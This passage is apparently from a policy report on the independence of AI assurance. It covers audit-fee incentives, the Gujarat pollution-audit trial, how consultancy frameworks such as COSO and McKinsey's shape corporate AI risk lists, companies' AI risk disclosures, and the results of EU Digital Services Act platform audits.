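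Low audit fees may contribute to the problem. Notre Dame Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements* describes earlier research in which Beardsley found signs that offices turned to other services when clients pushed down audit prices. Lisic and colleagues note that in the 1980s and 1990s, people sometimes described audits as "loss leaders" that helped firms win consulting work. A firm could also underprice AI assurance for this reason, so a bank should be suspicious of an opinion priced below the cost of the testing it requires.

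### Bias that auditors don't notice

Most of this research treats leniency as a response to money, but an auditor can also be lenient without realising it. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued this in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). In one of their experiments, professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that they had been hired by the company under audit, and others by an outside party doing business with it. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to decide that its accounts followed the rules.

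The experiment simplified an audit. Nobody reviewed the auditors' work or could sue them, but they also had no fee to protect, and an imaginary client still changed their judgement. Real clients, whom auditors meet and may like, could have a larger effect.

AI assurance is quite open to this kind of bias because many of its criteria are vague. Two honest assurers could disagree about whether the late approval in March justifies qualifying the lender's report, and one who thinks of the lender as its client may lean towards a clean opinion. Banning that assurer from selling advice wouldn't change the fact that the lender hired it. Heavier penalties might not help much either, since people can't easily correct a bias they don't know they have.

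### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Raji and colleagues' main evidence on payment was a trial in Gujarat, India. The state required certain highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Gujarat already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

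*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system with the regulator. The study randomly assigned about half of its 473 plants to the new rules for two years.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
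| Fee per plant | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | A second team repeated a random 20% of readings |

The second team, from engineering colleges, arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent teams to a sample of plants under the existing system. The auditors there didn't know that anyone might check their work, so the researchers could see how honest they normally were.

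Gujarat limited the soot and dust from plants' boiler chimneys to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the existing system reported that 93% of plants met this limit, with 73% of all plants in a narrow band just below it. The second team found that only 41% met the limit and 19% were in the band. The auditors had been inventing readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they attracted attention.

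Across all the pollutants, auditors under the existing system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

Average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because plants put less pollution into the water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed a plant's behavior when the regulator was likely to punish it. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it took its harshest actions, such as cutting off electricity, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

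The trial doesn't show that central payment works by itself, because plants under the new system got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If auditors were checked but not randomly assigned, plants would still hire them, so they would still want a reputation for leniency.

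Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy bonuses began. But the researchers introduced the bonuses at every plant in the new system at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

The results also cover only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to bribe the people checking them. The researchers tentatively estimate the new system's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

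The auditors in Gujarat probably misreported deliberately, so the trial provides little evidence about unconscious bias. Random assignment might also reduce unconscious bias by making auditors feel less like the plant's employees, but the trial didn't measure this effect.

### Two remedies for AI assurance

The evidence is stronger for changing who chooses, pays and checks an AI assurer than for banning the assurer from selling advice. The Gujarat trial of pollution audits used random assignment and a reliable second measurement, and it found a large effect. Most research on non-audit services compares companies that chose for themselves what to buy, and the results often conflict. But pollution audits in one Indian state are very different from AI assurance, and nobody has run a similar trial of a ban on advice.

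Some AI tests would be easier to check than measurements of chimney emissions, which change from week to week. A saved copy of the lender's model can score the same applications again under the same conditions, so a second team could rerun a random 20% of an assurer's tests and compare the results. For this to work, the lender would have to save each monthly version of the model, along with the test data and settings.

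Opinions that depend on judgement would be harder to check. A second assurer can confirm that the March approval came two days late, but it can't prove that the first assurer was wrong to treat the delay as minor. Clear criteria would help the second assurer identify a lenient report. For example, the standard could require a qualified opinion for any release without prior approval.

Vague criteria would also make random checks a weaker deterrent. In the earlier calculation, an assurer that softened a finding protected $3 million in future profit but lost $40 million if caught. Suppose checkers examine 20% of reports at random.

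| Chance that a check exposes a softened finding | Loss if exposed | Expected loss | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40 million | $8 million | No |
| 25%, because the criteria are vague | $40 million | $2 million | Yes |
| 100% | $10 million, because the contract caps damages | $2 million | Yes |

A regulator would therefore need clear criteria and meaningful penalties as well as checks. It would also need the power to require assurance. Gujarat's plants had to submit audits, but AI assurance is mostly voluntary, so a lender that did not want a randomly chosen assurer could go without one.

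The bank that funds the lender could do part of this without a new law. It could make assurance a condition of the loan, choose the assurer itself and add the cost to the interest rate. The assurer would then have a reason to please the bank. Most banks want to know about problems before they lend, although one that earned high fees from the lender might prefer not to know.

The case for a ban depends on how broad the ban is. A narrow ban on firms assessing AI systems they have advised on is reasonable, even though the evidence of actual harm is mixed, because readers distrust opinions from a company's own adviser and the company can hire another firm. Research on company accounts may also understate the danger of self-review in AI assurance, because accountants have detailed rules for judging one another's work and AI assurers don't.

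The evidence for a broad ban on assurers selling any AI advice is weaker. Lisic and colleagues found little sign that audits suffered after 2002 when firms sold advice mainly to companies they did not audit. Separating assurance from advice can also make a profession less attractive. After Sarbanes-Oxley, accountants became less likely to move into consulting, their pay fell relative to that of consultants in the same firms, and the quality of accounting students declined. An assurance-only AI firm could have similar trouble attracting data scientists.

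A regulator that already requires checks on hiring or credit models could test both remedies. For half of the companies, it could assign assurers at random, pay them from a levy and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Within each half, it could bar a random group of assurers from selling advice to the companies they check. Comparing the four groups would show how much each remedy improved the reports, and whether companies fixed their models as a result.

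## How the firms' frameworks influence what companies count as AI risk

An assurer judges a company against criteria that usually begin as a list of risks. Many companies get this list from an adviser, and they may come to see only the AI risks in their adviser's framework.

Suppose the lender's adviser uses a framework that covers inaccuracy, bias and data leaks, but not the harm to an applicant who is wrongly refused and can't appeal. The risk assessment then leaves out appeals, so the lender buys no control for them and the assurer has no criterion to test. The bank receives a clean opinion, even though nobody decided that appeals were unimportant.

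But the lender might have ignored appeals even without an adviser, since refused applicants bring it no revenue. Most of the evidence shows only that companies' risk lists resemble the firms' frameworks. The firms may have influenced the lists, or the lists and frameworks may both follow the same laws and news.

### Why a framework might spread

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organisations that a company depends on, such as a bank that won't fund a lender that has no AI policy. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody knows the right answer. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train in similar ways and carry their habits between employers. For example, a former KPMG manager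 who becomes the lender's chief risk officer will probably bring KPMG's risk categories.

Researchers have begun applying these ideas to AI. According to *Reconfiguring Digital Accountability* (2025), organisations often imitate early adopters and industry leaders to avoid looking like laggards. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (2024), a study of AI risk management in financial organisations, predicts that both regulation and imitation will matter. It also draws on a rival idea, contingency theory, which holds that no control system is best everywhere and that organisations fit theirs to their circumstances. On that view, a lender and a hospital with the same adviser should end up with quite different lists of AI risks. Critics of DiMaggio and Powell's approach also say it makes organisations look too passive, and managers can indeed ignore an adviser's report.

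In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that organisations reshape their work to make it easier to audit. Accounting firms have a commercial reason to encourage this, because they can sell controls and opinions only for risks that someone can check. An assurer can confirm that the lender's staff ran a bias test every month, but it would struggle to give an opinion on whether the lender's model, together with similar models at other lenders, had shut a whole town out of credit.

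The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that governments and companies that keep hiring consultants lose the ability to do the work themselves, and eventually the ability to judge it. Many of their examples come from government, so the argument is less well supported for private companies. Still, few boards could easily challenge an adviser's list of AI risks. Only 2.7% of directors at S&P 500 companies had disclosed AI expertise by 2025, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*.

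Companies show signs of becoming less dependent on outsiders, at least for technology. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey report, says that many business leaders used to assume AI was beyond their own technology teams and now ask what they would need to build tools themselves (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Writing software in-house gives a company more people who could notice a risk missing from a consultant's list, though it doesn't teach the company which risks to look for.

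### What a shared framework is good for

A small lender with one compliance officer can't research every way an AI system might fail. A framework gives that officer a reasonable list to start from, at little cost, and includes problems that other companies have already run into. The bank that funds the lender can also compare it with other lenders more easily if they use the same categories.

Defenders of the firms can also say that their frameworks mostly repackage public rules. McKinsey and Stanford's AI Index surveyed organisations about which regulations and standards influenced their decisions on responsible AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 60% named the EU's data protection law, 43% the EU AI Act, 36% ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute. Only 12% said that no regulation or standard had influenced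 them. But the survey didn't offer advisers' frameworks as an answer, so it can't show whether companies read the NIST framework themselves or learned about it from a consultant.

When advisers repackage existing frameworks, they also choose what to keep. NIST's framework covers harm to people, organisations and wider systems such as the environment, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI could affect individuals and society. An adviser who keeps only the risks to the client leaves out much of what is in both documents.

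### COSO

Accounting firms have already shaped what counts as an internal control in the United States. Five American accounting and finance bodies, including the AICPA, sponsor a private group called the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). Coopers & Lybrand, now part of PwC, wrote COSO's first internal control framework, published in 1992. PwC wrote COSO's enterprise risk management framework in 2004 and the current version of the internal control framework in 2013.

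COSO's control framework became the default in the United States after 2002. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required managers of public companies to assess their financial controls, and the SEC told them to use a suitable, recognised framework. The SEC said that COSO's qualified but didn't require companies to choose it. Auditors had to use the same framework as their client, and they already knew COSO's well. Nearly every American public company came to use it.

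COSO is a good precedent for an accounting firm's framework becoming the normal way to think about a problem. But companies adopted it because a law required them to report on their controls and a regulator had approved the framework. No American law requires most companies to report on their AI controls in this way, and companies can choose among several competing frameworks. COSO's success also doesn't show that it distorted anyone's view of risk, since companies may have found it useful.

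COSO has published guidance on AI twice, and Big Four staff helped write it both times. Three people from Deloitte & Touche wrote a 2021 paper on using COSO's risk management framework for AI, according to *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, from Tennessee's accountancy society (TSCPA). The second document, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett and Eulerich, 2026), came out on 23 February 2026 (Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, 2026). Its lead authors were academics, and their co-authors included one person from Meta and one from EY, who wrote in a personal capacity.

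Emett and Eulerich classify AI systems by what they do, because products and suppliers change too quickly to classify by. They sort uses into eight types, such as extracting data, processing transactions, forecasting and chatting with people. For each type they suggest minimum controls under the five parts of COSO's framework: control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. They also suggest measurements that managers can track and auditors can use as evidence.

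The lender could apply this to its customer service chatbot by naming one person responsible for it, writing a policy on what data staff may put into it, and requiring approval for changes to its prompts. Staff would treat the chatbot's answers as claims to check. This is sensible advice, and a small lender might not have thought to require approval for prompt changes. But the guidance doesn't explicitly cover other kinds of AI, so the scoring model that decides who gets a loan is outside its scope, even though many of the same principles would apply.

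Emett and Eulerich describe their mapping of controls as "audit-ready" and say it eliminates the gap between governance frameworks and audit requirements. Accounting firms soon took up this theme. In *Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice*, Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner wrote for Deloitte that COSO's guidance turns broad principles into control design, monitoring and audit-ready documentation. In April, KPMG's *COSO releases roadmap on internal control over generative AI* (2026) explained how to combine the guidance with the firm's own guide to AI in financial reporting. RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026) followed in May.

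RSM Canada went furthest in *COSO aligns AI governance with internal control guidance* (2026), which calls generative AI risk "an internal control challenge, not a policy discussion". This closely resembles the preference Power described, and it is wrong for some of the lender's most important decisions. Whether a refused applicant should be able to appeal to a person is a policy question. A control can ensure that staff handle appeals on time, but only after the lender has decided to allow them.

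KPMG (2026) more carefully distinguished COSO's frameworks, which set authoritative expectations, from material such as the AI guidance, which only helps companies apply them. A company can therefore comply with COSO's framework without following the AI guidance. The distinction may matter less in practice if auditors start asking for the controls in the guidance.

### What the lists include and leave out

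*The AI Risk Repository* (2024), a catalogue built by MIT researchers, helps in comparing these lists. It sorts AI risks into seven domains and now holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. The catalogue is broader than any one firm's list, but it would omit any risk that all 74 frameworks missed.

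The table compares three lists with the MIT domains: the generative AI risks in COSO's guidance, the short description of what responsible AI covers in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, and the 15 risks that Tinkoff and colleagues offered respondents in McKinsey's 2026 survey.

Under the coding rule, an item counts towards a domain if the harm it describes belongs there, and one item can count towards two domains. Items about the company's own exposure or management, such as reputation, compliance, intellectual property, data governance and oversight of suppliers, don't count towards any domain. Only the lists count, not the surrounding text.

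| MIT domain | COSO, 2026 | McKinsey's description | McKinsey's 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Bias and fairness | Fairness | Equity and fairness |
| Privacy and security | Security and privacy | Privacy; security | Personal privacy |
| Misinformation | Reliability (plausible but false output) | None | Inaccuracy |
| Malicious actors and misuse | None | None | AI-driven social engineering; AI-driven hacking; national security; political stability |
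| Human-computer interaction | None | None | None |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | None | None | Job displacement; environmental impact |
| System safety, failures and limitations | Data quality; reliability; explainability | Explainability; transparency | Inaccuracy; explainability; unintended actions; physical safety |

Some of these placements are debatable. Another coder might count intellectual property as an economic harm to writers and artists, or put AI-driven hacking under security.

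Fairness, privacy and explainability appear on all three lists. A technical team can test most of these qualities, at least roughly, and an accountant can check that the team ran the tests.

None of the lists has an item on human-computer interaction, which includes people trusting AI too much and losing control over their own decisions. COSO's guidance addresses excessive trust by telling staff to check what AI produces, but it doesn't list excessive trust as a risk. At the lender, a loan officer who decides borderline cases might start approving whatever the score suggests, so the lender would still have a human review step but no one would be checking the score.

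Concentration of power is missing too. COSO's item on suppliers covers how little a company can see of its supplier's model, but not what happens if a few developers come to control technology that every lender needs. The omission is defensible for a single lender, whose internal controls can do little about the structure of the AI industry, but it is more serious if the client is one of those developers.

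The only item close to loss of control is "unauthorized or unintended action" in McKinsey's survey. It could mean an AI system that resists correction or an agent that emails the wrong customer. Most companies that select it are probably thinking of errors like the second.

Harm to outsiders appears in these frameworks mainly as a cost to the company. Emett and Eulerich describe bias as a source of legal, regulatory and reputational exposure, and of poor decisions that could reduce revenue or raise costs. A lender that follows this reasoning may well fix a biased model, but it has less reason to if the applicants are unlikely to sue and the lost business is small. It could get a fuller list of harms by asking refused applicants and consumer groups what goes wrong before consulting a framework.

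Short descriptions exaggerate these gaps. McKinsey's description of responsible AI covers three of the seven domains, while its survey covers six. The absence of a subject from a firm's list of principles is therefore weak evidence that its consultants never raise it, and lists from McKinsey and COSO can't represent every firm's work with clients.

### The firms' surveys

McKinsey also publishes figures on how many companies worry about each risk. It questioned about 500 organisations for its AI trust survey between December 2025 and January 2026, and Stanford HAI published the results for 15 risks. The table below shows some of these results.

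| Risk | Considered it relevant | Actively mitigated it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |
| Job displacement | 16% | 11% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% |
| Political stability | 4% | 3% |

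Attention to fairness is falling. In the previous survey, 34% of organisations considered it relevant and 29% were doing something about it.

McKinsey put job displacement on the list, yet only 16% of organisations considered it relevant. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the claim that frameworks influence what companies count as AI risk. By contrast, Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that job displacement was among the public's top three concerns about AI, along with misinformation and data privacy, and JUST Capital (2026) called it "a central social tension".

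Companies know that AI may eliminate jobs. In McKinsey's other survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 39% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year, although only 14% said it had done so in the past year. Many managers probably see a smaller payroll as a benefit rather than a risk. Naming a risk in a framework won't make a company care about it if the harm falls on somebody else.

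The choice of categories affects what surveys can measure. McKinsey added autonomous or unintended actions to the latest round of its trust survey, and 44% of organisations called the risk relevant. Some of them must have been worried about it a year earlier, when the survey did not list it. There is still no category for concentration of power, so these surveys cannot show how many companies worry about it.

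McKinsey also chooses what to emphasise. Its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes the gap between awareness and action as especially pronounced for intellectual property (11 percentage points) and privacy (10 points), but the gap is largest for unintended actions (15 points).

The same survey scores each organisation from one to four on McKinsey's AI Trust Maturity Model. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3. This year McKinsey added a fifth dimension to the model, for governing AI agents, and only about a third of organisations reached level three on it. An organisation that had changed nothing could therefore have a new weakness under the model. The addition was reasonable, since more companies now use agents, but it also gave McKinsey something new to advise on.

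McKinsey reports that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI scored higher and were far more likely to get substantial profit from AI. It concludes that such spending enables "sustained value creation". That doesn't follow from the survey, because big spenders tend to be big companies, which may score higher and earn more from AI for many other reasons. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend that much, while most of those with under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million.

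These figures reach people who may never hire McKinsey. Stanford published them in its annual AI Index, and a newsletter from the bank MUFG (2026) reproduced the findings on which departments run AI governance. The newsletter presents the findings as coming from a survey by McKinsey and Stanford, so its readers might reasonably treat McKinsey's categories as a neutral standard.

Deloitte and EY do the same thing as McKinsey. Deloitte surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders for *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), and it promoted its AI controls service partly by pointing out how few companies govern agents well. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (McLain and Jackson, 2026) uses EY's AI Risk and Governance Survey to discuss closing a "confidence gap." These gaps may be real, but the firms have an incentive to find them because they sell services to close them.

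### What companies tell investors

Company reports show which AI risks managers are willing to disclose. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual filings by over 7,000 American public companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in the filings for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. By then, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but did not mention it when describing their business.

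Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences from 50 of the companies by hand to see what those companies were worried about. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Mentions of cyberattacks, fraud and technical failures were growing, but many statements were generic or gave few details about what the company was doing. The sample is small, and the ten largest technology companies supplied a large share of the sentences.

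Companies worry about competitive risk, the chance that rivals will use AI better. It isn't on COSO's or McKinsey's list, so companies can identify AI risks without a framework, and they are quickest to identify those that threaten their profits.

The largest companies show a similar pattern. In 2025, 38% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a risk to their reputation from AI and 20% disclosed a cybersecurity risk, according to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025). Among the more specific risks, 45 companies cited AI projects that disappoint, 42 cited mistakes in AI that customers use, and 24 cited intellectual property. These disclosures fit well with Power's argument in his 2004 essay *The Risk Management of Everything* that organisations were increasingly preoccupied with protecting their own reputations.

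Securities law is a simpler explanation than any framework for why companies' AI disclosures lean towards their own interests. American companies must tell investors about the main risks to the company or its securities. A lender has to disclose that a biased model could lead to a lawsuit, but it has no duty in the same disclosure to describe what happens to the applicants it refuses. Disclosures would lean this way even if the Big Four had published nothing about AI.

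The timing doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. Among S&P 500 companies, disclosure of AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% by December 2025, and The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found a similar shift after 2023 at large European companies. The firms were launching AI services in those years, but ChatGPT had also appeared in late 2022, the SEC was warning companies about misleading statements on AI, and the EU was finishing its AI Act.

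Companies may also be copying one another. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues list earlier reviews of AI disclosures by the law firms Weil and Orrick, by Deloitte, and by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. A lawyer drafting the lender's first AI disclosure could easily use such a review to see what other companies had written. If so, law firms might influence these disclosures as much as accountants and consultants do.

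In Britain, mentions of AI risk have grown faster than substantive disclosures. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used language models to analyse annual reports and found that 41.2% mentioned AI as a risk in 2025, about fifteen times the share in 2020. Only 4.3% gave substantive disclosures, which describe a specific way harm could happen together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Almost none disclosed harm that had already occurred.

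Companies on London's Main Market disclosed AI risk at nine times the rate of those on AIM, its market for smaller companies. Larger companies hire more consultants, but they also have more lawyers, more investor scrutiny and bigger AI projects, so this comparison can't isolate the consultants' influence.

### EY and the White House Accord

A firm's attempt to influence companies is easier to observe than the effect. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Two days later, EY published advice for companies in general.

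Jackson, Depa and colleagues (2026), in *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence*, promised to show how enterprises could build trust in AI through "governance, controls, independent assurance and board oversight". The last three match the Accord's main elements almost exactly, and the full title ends with "trust must now be proven". On 4 November, EY followed with *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which urged more active board oversight.

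The Accord places no duty on the lender. Its signatories build the most powerful AI systems in the world, while the lender buys a chatbot and retrains a scoring model every month. Good controls and an attentive board would still help the lender, for reasons mostly unrelated to superintelligence. The lender's directors should worry more about the default test that leaves out refused applicants than about an AI system escaping human control.

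EY's articles show how pressure on one group of companies can reach another. The six companies made promises to the White House, and EY presented similar measures to companies that had made no such commitments. A director who reads that the leading AI companies have accepted outside audits may feel that a responsible board should ask for one too. Duggan is a partner in EY's risk consulting practice and Jackson leads AI work in its assurance business, so they work in the parts of EY that sell the advice and the assurance such a board might buy.

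However, EY had the idea before the Accord. It was already selling AI governance work in 2025, and it published McLain and Jackson's article on AI governance two weeks before the signing. The Accord gave EY a timely reason to repeat advice it already offered. Publication dates don't show whether any board acted on that advice.

### From similarity to influence

The most direct evidence comes from companies that adopt an adviser's material as their own rules. PwC's *The AI trust dividend* describes a global pharmaceutical distributor working with PwC UK on a playbook for governing AI and a framework for testing it. Once the playbook is in force, PwC's ideas will partly determine which risks the distributor's developers look for. However, PwC chose this example to promote its work, and it reports benefits the playbook "will" bring rather than results. The playbook is also meant to match regulations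 and industry expectations, so the distributor might have written something similar without PwC.

*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) points out that many organisations know of a framework but have not meaningfully adopted it. It tested whether the language of NIST's framework could guide decisions in consumer lending, using four roles, two AI systems and three hard cases that varied in difficulty. Reducing risk proved harder than producing other kinds of value for governance. A framework can also generate activity that only looks like governance. The lender could, for example, set up new committees without fixing its faulty default test.

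In the McKinsey and AI Index survey, 59% of organisations said gaps in knowledge and training held back their work on responsible AI, and 48% blamed limited resources or budgets. These companies may be the most likely to adopt a consultant's list of AI risks unchanged, because they have nobody to challenge it. They may also be the least able to act on it.

A better test would check whether an unusual item in one firm's framework later appears in its clients' policies. For example, McKinsey's trust survey lists "resource misuse", but COSO's guidance doesn't. If companies began naming it as a risk soon after hiring McKinsey, and similar companies with other advisers didn't, McKinsey's influence would be the most likely explanation. Researchers could run the same comparison when a company changes advisers. Both tests would require knowing which firms advise which companies on AI. American public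 companies must disclose what they pay their auditors, but they don't have to name the consultants who write their AI policies.

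## What private audits of algorithms have found so far

The bank that funds the hypothetical lender usually sees only an assurer's opinion of the AI. Three records give some idea of how much such an opinion reveals: the yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union, the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring software, and the SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that AI companies show their customers. The platform audits are the most useful because companies have to publish them and a regulator has since ruled on some of the duties they cover.

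### The terms of the EU's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must tell users what happened to posts they reported, explain how their recommender systems choose what to show, and assess "systemic risks" such as harm to elections, public health or children. Article 37 requires each company to hire an independent auditor to check every year whether it met these duties.

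The Act limits the auditor's ties to the platform:

- It can't have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards.
- It can't carry out these audits for the same platform for more than 10 years in a row.
- Its fee can't depend on the result.

The EU's detailed rules apply the first limit to every firm in the auditor's network, as Zornetta explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026). A KPMG firm in one country therefore can't audit a platform that a KPMG firm elsewhere has just advised on the DSA. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor. American accountants who give opinions on AI face no such fixed ban and must only reduce the threat to their independence to an acceptable level.

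| Auditor | Services audited in the first round |
|---|---|
| EY | Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Shopping, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat |
| Deloitte | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando |
| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok |
| FTI Consulting | X |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia |

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of these 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). PwC carried out none. Zornetta credits EY with nine audits, but that count would leave one service without an auditor.

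Many of the firms already worked for the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. EY also audited the accounts of Apple, Alphabet and Meta, and Deloitte audited those of Microsoft, which owns Bing and LinkedIn. The 12-month limit on non-audit services doesn't cover auditing accounts. At these companies, the auditor could lose its financial audit work as well as the platform audit fee.

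FTI Consulting is a business advisory firm, not one of the accounting networks. In its report on X, FTI Consulting (2024) declared that it had checked for conflicts of interest and that its team had done no work for X in the previous 12 months. But the Act's limit covers the whole firm, and readers can't tell from the declaration whether other FTI staff had advised X.

### What the auditors concluded

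The auditor gives a conclusion on each duty. "Positive" means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means the same, but the auditor also suggests improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks, which come from the platform itself, according to the text of the rules on Eurlexa. "Negative" means the platform did not comply.

In the first round of Digital Services Act audits, published in late 2024, 18 of the 19 reports were negative overall, according to van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024), who work for KPMG in the Netherlands. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) later put the share at 84%, or 16 reports, probably because some verdicts were classified differently. In the second round, 19 of 23 reports were negative. Stripchat received the only fully positive verdict, Snapchat received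 a positive verdict with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall verdict.

A platform gets one of these negative verdicts if it fails even a single duty. If a platform had 70 duties and a 6% chance of failing each, independently of the others, it would pass them all only about 1% of the time (0.94^70 ≈ 0.013). A negative verdict therefore doesn't show whether a platform sent one notice late or had serious failures throughout.

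Conclusions on individual duties were much more favorable. The share that were positive rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, and the share that were negative fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, which audits platforms itself, describes this as steady improvement. But the second round included four newcomers, and the percentages seem to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

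Auditors also used the labels differently. In the second round, X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any duty but gave a negative overall verdict because the European Commission, which enforces the DSA on large platforms, had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram received no overall verdict for the same reason. Wikipedia went from being the only platform without a negative conclusion to having the highest share of them. KPMG's counting may explain part of that change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law and KPMG applied it to every duty within the article.

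Still, the audits turned up faults that outsiders couldn't have found alone. Zornetta reports that in the first round, auditors found material inaccuracies in the transparency disclosures of nearly all the platforms. FTI found that X seemed to enforce its rules differently for accounts with large followings. Platforms must promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of the conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15% a year earlier.

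The auditors' evidence came largely from the platforms. According to Zornetta, most auditors tested samples of individual cases instead of relying on the platform's controls, but there was little sign that they tested anything beyond what the platform supplied. Few systematically compared a platform's transparency report with the EU's public database of moderation decisions. If a platform fails to log some of its decisions, auditors can't find the missing ones by sampling the log.

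### Recommender systems and systemic risk

The duties that bear most directly on algorithms produced very different results. The table gives KPMG's figures for the second round.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the main parameters of recommender systems | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer recommendations not based on profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
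| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

In the first round, between 13% and 25% of conclusions on the recommender duties were negative. Those negative conclusions have since disappeared, which is a good sign for disclosure but reveals little about what the algorithms do. The duties require a platform to explain which factors its recommender uses and to let users change some of them. A platform can pass even if its recommender steers teenagers towards dieting videos, because that risk falls under the systemic risk duties.

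KPMG notes that many platforms' explanations still give too little detail about how they weight each parameter. For example, if a platform discloses that it considers both "posts you liked" and "posts you paused on", but not that pausing counts ten times as much, users will misunderstand why they see particular posts.

On systemic risk, Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether the platform had followed procedure by documenting its assessment and linking each risk to a response. Their recommendations were procedural too. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer policy on when to carry out an extra assessment before launching a feature. Platforms must do this when the feature is likely to have a critical impact on risks. None of the three auditors said that a particular launch should have triggered an extra assessment.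 Saying so would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

Auditors of four platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) gave no conclusion on these duties because the Commission was already investigating them. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

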